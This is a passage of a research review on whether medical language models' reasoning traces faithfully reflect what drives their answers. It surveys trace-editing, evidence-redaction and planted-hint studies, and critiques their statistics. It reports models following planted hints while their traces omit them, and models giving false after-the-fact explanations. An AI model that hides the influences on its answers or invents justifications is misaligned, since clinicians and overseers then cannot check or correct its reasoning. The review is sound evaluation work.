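One weakness of the image result is that LLaVA-Med's reasoning averages only 10.7 words and can simply state the answer, as "the heart appears enlarged" does when the question is whether the heart is enlarged. Changing "enlarged" to "normal" then tests whether the model will contradict a conclusion it has apparently just stated, which is easier to pass than a test of whether it follows an argument. When the edit changed left to right, LLaVA-Med followed it in only 17.2% of cases and MedGemma in 47.4%, compared with 86.0%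 and 74.3% for edits to whether something was present. There were only 29 and 38 left–right cases, but confusing the two sides can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong one.

A trace can control the answer and still leave out part of what caused it. A model might write a pessimistic trace about Mrs Lind's metastases because her drug list is long, and then predict death because the trace is pessimistic. Rewriting the trace would change the prediction, so the trace would pass this test, but only shortening the drug list in her record would reveal that the list had influenced the trace.

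### Removing the evidence that a trace quotes

Afolabi and colleagues edited the question instead. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 the same 100 licensing-exam questions. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and support each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again.

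They describe this as removing steps from the model's reasoning, but they remove evidence from the question and leave the trace unedited. The model then writes new reasoning from the incomplete question, so the experiment tests whether the answer depends on the evidence cited in the trace, not on the trace itself. Jiang and colleagues also describe the experiment as removing reasoning steps when they call it the closest existing attempt to measure faithfulness in clinical reasoning.

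| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Questions first answered correctly | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Damage: removals that made a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Rescue: removals that made a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Accuracy after removals | 90% | 78% | 84% |

Only about one removal in ten changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that many of the cited steps did not cause the answer. The example in their paper shows why this conclusion may be too strong. A six-month-old boy has repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but his several hospital stays for bacterial infections remain in the next sentence.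 Even without any mention of infections, the silver hair and the blood cells would support the same diagnosis, so a doctor who had used all three findings would not change the answer either.

They also report that rescue exceeded damage for all three models, so that removing a step "improved predictions more often than it harmed them". The two rates have different denominators, though. The rescue rate covers only the questions that each model first got wrong, which were 8 for ChatGPT, 14 for Claude and 11 for Gemini. If A is the original accuracy, D the damage rate and R the rescue rate, then:

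accuracy after removals = A · (1 − D) + (1 − A) · R

For Claude this gives 0.86 × 0.89 + 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.785, so its accuracy fell by between seven and eight points. This matches the paper's table, but the paper's text gives a fall of one point. Removing evidence also lowered the other two models' accuracy, as one would expect if the models were using it.

A high rescue rate on so few questions is also weak evidence of bad reasoning. Models tend to get questions wrong when their confidence is low, and a low-confidence answer may change on any second attempt. Afolabi and colleagues used default settings, which usually involve some randomness, and don't report how often answers changed when the models were rerun with nothing removed. Without that rate, we can't tell how many of the changes, in either direction, came from the redaction.

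Removing all the stated reasons at once deals with the problem of overlapping evidence. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a test of this kind for software that decides whether patients qualify for a clinical trial. When the software rejects a patient, a language model edits the chart just enough to remove every reason given, and the software reviews it again. If a patient was rejected only for poor kidney function and an earlier drug, editing both out of the chart should make the patient eligible. A second rejection would mean the stated reasons were incomplete.

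### Forecasts of patient outcomes

Some explanations of forecasts need no experiment, because researchers produced them in a way that rules out any influence on the forecast. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMSurvival, which trains a language model to decide which of two patients will die first. To score a new patient, the model makes 50 such comparisons with patients from the training data. The risk score is the share of comparisons in which it expects the new patient to die first. In intensive care, the Llama version had a C-index of 0.776, versus 0.753 for a standard statistical model.

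The trained model answers only "a" or "b". Wei and colleagues got the explanations from the original Llama and Qwen models, which had not had the survival training. They told these models which patient would die first and asked for a reason. Each explanation was therefore written after the ranking, by a model that did not make the ranking.

In the printed intensive-care example, the input consists of severity points, where more points mean greater danger. Patient b, ranked to die first, has more points than patient a only for age (18 against 12), which neither model's explanation mentions. Llama's explanation is that b has a higher admission score (8 against 6), but b's score in the input is 0. Qwen's explanation is that b's lower scores for blood pressure and oxygen are signs of poor circulation and low oxygen, but lower scores mean that b was healthier on both.

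Wei and colleagues accept that their examples "do not establish causal interpretability", but they also call the explanations coherent and grounded in known risk factors. That description is fair for their other example, in which the models cite an older woman's additional illnesses as a reason to expect a fracture. But the intensive-care explanations are false, and a doctor who saw them without the input could not tell.

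Palacios and colleagues ran a more serious test on Cedar, the system that forecasts outcomes for young people with diabetes. They hid values in a patient's record that Cedar had cited and ran the forecast again, for 110 forecasts in all. Hiding one cited value moved the predicted probability by 0.10 or more in only 8% of cases for type 2 diabetes and 5% for type 1. In type 2 diabetes, hiding the ten values that Cedar had ranked most important moved the probability by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for ten values chosen at random.

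This is good evidence that Cedar's citations identify information that matters to its forecasts. It also supports the objection to removing one piece of evidence at a time, since values that seemed unimportant alone had a large effect together. Palacios and colleagues also hid everything that Cedar had not cited, and the probability moved by only 0.05 on average. This result is weaker evidence, because Cedar cited more than 25 values per forecast, so much of the record was still visible.

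However, the experiment changes the record, not the written reasoning. Cedar outputs the probability first, then the table of citations, then the reasoning, so that a length limit can't cut off the forecast. The reasoning therefore can't have produced that probability. The model later checks the citations and may revise the probability, but the written reasoning is still an account given afterwards. It is decorative by Xu and colleagues' definition, even though it mostly cites the right evidence.

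Other experiments on forecasts also leave the trace unedited. *Vital Trace* (2026) edits signs of serious illness in the record, for example by raising a low blood pressure to a safer level, and checks whether the predicted risk falls. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses pairs of similar real patients, including some from a dataset on breast cancer recurrence. Other language models read the trace for one patient and predict the original model's forecast for the other. If the trace makes their predictions more accurate, it contains information about how the original model makes its forecasts.

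No published study seems to have corrupted the trace of a medical outcome predictor to see whether the forecast changed. OncoReason's models would suit such an experiment because they write their reasoning before the forecast and predict survival in months, which can show small changes that a choice between four options would hide. One could change "resistance to chemotherapy" to "good response" in a trace, leave the patient's record as it is, and have the model write only the forecast. Rewording the same sentence without changing its meaning would show how much the forecast changes because of wording alone. Adding a gloomy sentence with no medical facts would test whether the forecast depends on the reasons in the trace or only on its tone.

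## Planting a hint to see whether the trace admits it

When researchers remove evidence from a record, the rest may still support the same answer. Adding a cue that shouldn't decide the answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, gives a clearer result. The researcher asks the question with and without the cue. If the model chooses C without the cue and B with it, the cue probably changed the answer, and the researcher can check whether the trace mentions the cue.

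Suppose a model gets 100 questions, each with a cue that points to a wrong option. It switches to that option on 60 questions, and 15 of those 60 traces mention the cue. The other 45 contain only medical reasons for answers the model would probably not have chosen without the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023 with general reasoning questions. Barez and colleagues recount that Turpin's team put the correct option in the same position in every example in a prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position for a new question, and their traces never mentioned the pattern.

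### Explicit hints and answer position

Afolabi and colleagues tried both kinds of cue on the 100 licensing-exam questions from their redaction experiment. In one test they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with the answer.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
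| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Reasoning mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Claude followed the hint about as often in responses that mentioned it (41 of 51) as in those that did not (39 of 49). When the hint was correct, no model's reasoning mentioned it, perhaps because the models could usually justify the right answer without it.

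These hints are so blunt that a model could treat "the correct answer is B" as an answer key and the request for reasoning as a request to justify B, which would make its compliance less alarming. Afolabi and colleagues detected mentions of the hint with a list of fixed phrases, all containing "hint" or "hinted", so a response stating that "the question gives B as correct" would count as not mentioning it. They spot-checked the detector against human judgement and found no errors, but they describe its rates as lower bounds.

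In the other test, the correct answer was at position B in all three worked examples but somewhere else in the new question. The models wrongly chose B on only one or two questions in 100. None of their explanations mentioned position, but this omission isn't a flaw, because position had little or no effect on the answers.

Gemini may be an exception. It got 97% right when the correct answer was not at B and 80% when it was, compared with 87% when the examples had no pattern. If the pattern had made Gemini choose B more often, the first score would have fallen and the second would have risen. The pattern may instead have made Gemini avoid B, which a measure that counts only moves towards B would not detect.

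### Seven kinds of hint

In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions, using subtler hints as well as blunt ones. The hints took the form of a clinical guideline, a user's suggestion, a highlighted option, an unreliable source, structured data such as metadata, a remark about scoring, and a reference to the model's earlier answer. Each kind of hint pointed to two different options in turn, and another language model judged whether the trace mentioned the hint.

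The benchmark separately scores accuracy without a hint, resistance to hints, and acknowledgement of hints. Resistance is 1 minus the share of hinted questions on which the model switches to the suggested option. The printed formula for acknowledgement is the share of all hinted questions on which the model both switches and mentions the hint. A model that switched on 20 of 100 hinted questions and mentioned the hint in 15 of those 20 would score 15% for acknowledgement, and a model that never switched would score zero.

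The results can't have come from that formula. The model QwQ-32B scored up to 84% for acknowledgement, which would require it to switch on at least 84% of the questions, yet its resistance was above average. In the published version, Ji and colleagues label the score a conditional probability, which presumably means the share of switches that the trace acknowledges. In the example above, that would be 15 out of 20, or 75%.

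When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it less than 10% of the time on average if it was in structured data, and also if it referred to an earlier answer. References to an earlier answer rarely changed the answer, so their low rate is based on few cases. GPT-4o followed hints less often than the open models did, but it acknowledged only about 20–30% of the ones it followed, so readers would usually get no warning that a hint had misled it.

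Ji and colleagues then combine resistance and acknowledgement into one "safety" score, so a model that follows bad hints can regain points by mentioning them. They report a universal trade-off between safety and accuracy, based on a correlation of −0.53. With seven models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five, and the models' accuracy ranged only from 78% to 83%. This is weak evidence that making a model more accurate makes it less safe.

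### Fabricated evidence and bare assertions

A misleading cue can give a false reason for a wrong answer or just state the wrong answer. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared the two on 8,627 questions. If the right answer were pulmonary embolism, the first kind of cue might be "a swollen calf is typical of pneumonia", and the second might be "the answer is pneumonia". Both cues for a question pointed to the same wrong option, and each was a single sentence after the list of options.

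The researchers tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the open model gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4, whose full reasoning is hidden. They checked for mentions of the cue on a subset of 1,153 questions.

| | DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option, false reason | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option, bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Reply silent about the cue, false reason | 10% | 54% | 52% |
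| Reply silent about the cue, bare assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

Bare assertions misled all three models more often than false reasons did, and the models mentioned them less often in their replies. An assertion attributed to an authority increased how often GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 points for one attributed to the patient.

The two models with visible traces mentioned the cue in 81% to 98% of those traces, much more often than in the replies. Afolabi and colleagues examined only the short explanations in the replies, so ChatGPT and Gemini may have mentioned the hints in longer reasoning that the researchers never saw.

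Among replies that didn't mention a bare assertion, 61% to 88% had adopted the wrong answer, compared with only 2% to 15% of those that didn't mention a false reason. When a model didn't mention a false reason, then, it had usually ignored it. A mention rate that includes questions on which the model resisted the cue is therefore a poor measure of hidden influence.

Linzmayer and Elhadad next examined 40 of the small DeepSeek model's traces that never mentioned the cue but ended in the wrong answer the cue supported. They cut each trace at regular points, attached the opening part to the same question with the cue removed, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still tended towards the wrong answer, the opening part must have carried the cue's influence.

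With false reasons, the chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace, compared with about 72% of the way through with bare assertions. The false reasons seem to have shaped the argument from early on, while the assertions affected it later. But any trace settles on an answer as it nears its end, and the study has no matching traces written without a cue, so part of the late rise may not be due to the cue. The researchers also selected traces on which the cue had a clear effect, so these 40 traces can't be used to estimate how common such effects are.

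Finally, the researchers gave traces or replies to GPT-4.1-mini and asked how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had steered the answer. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers, it caught 78% of the misled answers when reading gpt-oss-120b's traces, but at most 32% when reading any model's replies. The prompt for these tests described typical signs of misled reasoning, which the researchers had drawn up from the same data. Without that description, the best result was 46%.

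Even 78% would be hard to use where misled answers are rare. If one answer in 100 were misled, a doctor would get about six false alarms for every real one.

### What an unmentioned cue shows

Barez and colleagues take it as a sign of unfaithfulness when few traces mention the hint, because a faithful trace has to include the factors that caused the answer, and a hint that reverses the answer is clearly one of them. They call traces that justify a hinted answer on other grounds "actively misleading". They also accept that a high rate of mentions would not prove the traces faithful, since the other steps might still have no effect on the answer.

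Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this test confuses an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, and a short text can't include them all. A trace might leave out the hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer.

They tested this with causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect of a hint that passes through the trace from the effect that bypasses it. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

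direct effect = p(hint, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

The model writes the original trace without the hint and the hinted trace with it. Suppose p is 10% with the original trace and no hint. Adding the hint while keeping the original trace raises p to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Swapping in the hinted trace without adding the hint raises p from 10% to 45%, an indirect effect of 35 points, even though the hinted trace never mentions the hint.

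For hints attributed to a professor, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small general-purpose models on all three sets of questions, and in some cases it exceeded the direct effect. The traces therefore influenced the answers even when they didn't mention the hint. But a trace that ends "so the answer is B" will make B more likely whether or not its reasons are good, so an indirect effect doesn't show that the stated reasons are the real ones. The medical experiment with shortened traces is more informative on this point, because false reasons influenced the answer long before the trace reached its conclusion.

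Zaman and Srivastava also sampled multiple traces for each question. With 16 traces, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor's hint rose to nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the two small Llama models. The researchers see this as evidence that many traces that don't mention the hint are incomplete.

This result is doubtful because the language model that detected the mentions was often wrong. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply that it wrongly reported a mention in about one silent trace in ten. If such errors were independent, it would report at least one false mention in 16 silent traces more than 80% of the time. The rate barely rose for the small models when the hint was in metadata or visual markers, so the detector can't have made errors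 that often for every kind of hint, but it may have for the professor's hint.

Barez and colleagues reply that hint tests may overstate the problem, but that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Much of the dispute is about definitions. Both sides can accept that a trace carried the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues would call such a trace unfaithful, while Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete. The omission matters to a doctor under either name, because a doctor can't discount an unknown influence. But the omission alone is poor evidence that the model reached its answer without using the trace.

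### How the detector changes the rate

The measured rate also depends on what counts as a mention. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three detectors to the same 10,276 traces, in which 12 open models had switched to the hinted answer on general rather than medical questions. A keyword search counted 74.4% of the traces as acknowledging the hint. Adding a panel of three language models to check the rest raised this to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 on its own counted 69.7%.

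The choice of detector also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the keywords and panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. An earlier study had put DeepSeek-R1's rate at 39%. Young's detectors put it between 74.8% and 94.8%, but the prompts and model versions also differed.

The detectors disagreed most about traces in which the model mentions a suggestion and then sets it aside. In a typical case, the model notes that a professor suggested B, analyses the problem, and says it also arrived at B. The keyword search counts this as acknowledgement. Claude doesn't, because the model presents the suggestion as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible, but Claude's seems better as a test of faithfulness. The model had given a different answer without the suggestion, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false.

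Claude was sometimes more lenient than the keyword search. It accepted a vague reference to the "expected format", which the keyword search had missed, as acknowledgement of a hint in metadata. Young had no human labels to settle such cases and recommends reporting a range from at least two detectors. The high mention rates in Linzmayer and Elhadad's traces would probably be lower with a stricter definition, because their detector counted any reference to the cue, whether or not the trace gave it as a reason.

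### A mistaken diagnosis in the notes

Real records contain misleading cues that nobody planted. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that staff can copy a diagnostic error from one note to the next until it looks like confirmed history. Suppose Mrs Lind, with her sudden breathlessness and swollen calf, arrives with a referral letter with a diagnosis of pneumonia. Her chest X-ray shows no pneumonia. Without the letter, a model that reads her record diagnoses a pulmonary embolism.

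The letter differs from an exam hint because it is real evidence. The referring doctor examined her and may have noticed something that the record lacks. In a good trace, the model would attribute the pneumonia diagnosis to the letter, compare it with the X-ray and the calf, explain why a clot fits better, and recommend a scan to check. If the model still favoured pneumonia, the trace should show that this rests on the letter, so that her doctor could call the colleague who wrote it.

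A bad trace might state that pneumonia is common during chemotherapy and can cause breathlessness, without mentioning the letter. Both statements are true, and a busy clinician could easily approve them. Her doctor might also take the model's diagnosis as a second opinion confirming the letter, when the model had only repeated it.

A researcher could test for this by running the case several times without the letter, with it, and with the same diagnosis attributed to a relative. The researcher should record whether the diagnosis changes and whether the trace gives the letter as a reason or only mentions it.

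The three medical experiments with hints all used multiple-choice questions, where following a wrong hint is plainly a mistake. Forecasts need a different standard. If the letter gave Mrs Lind only weeks to live, a model might be right to cut its forecast from 12 months to six, since the referring doctor's estimate is useful information. The trace should cite the letter as the reason for the shorter forecast, so that an oncologist who knows the estimate predates a successful treatment can disregard it.
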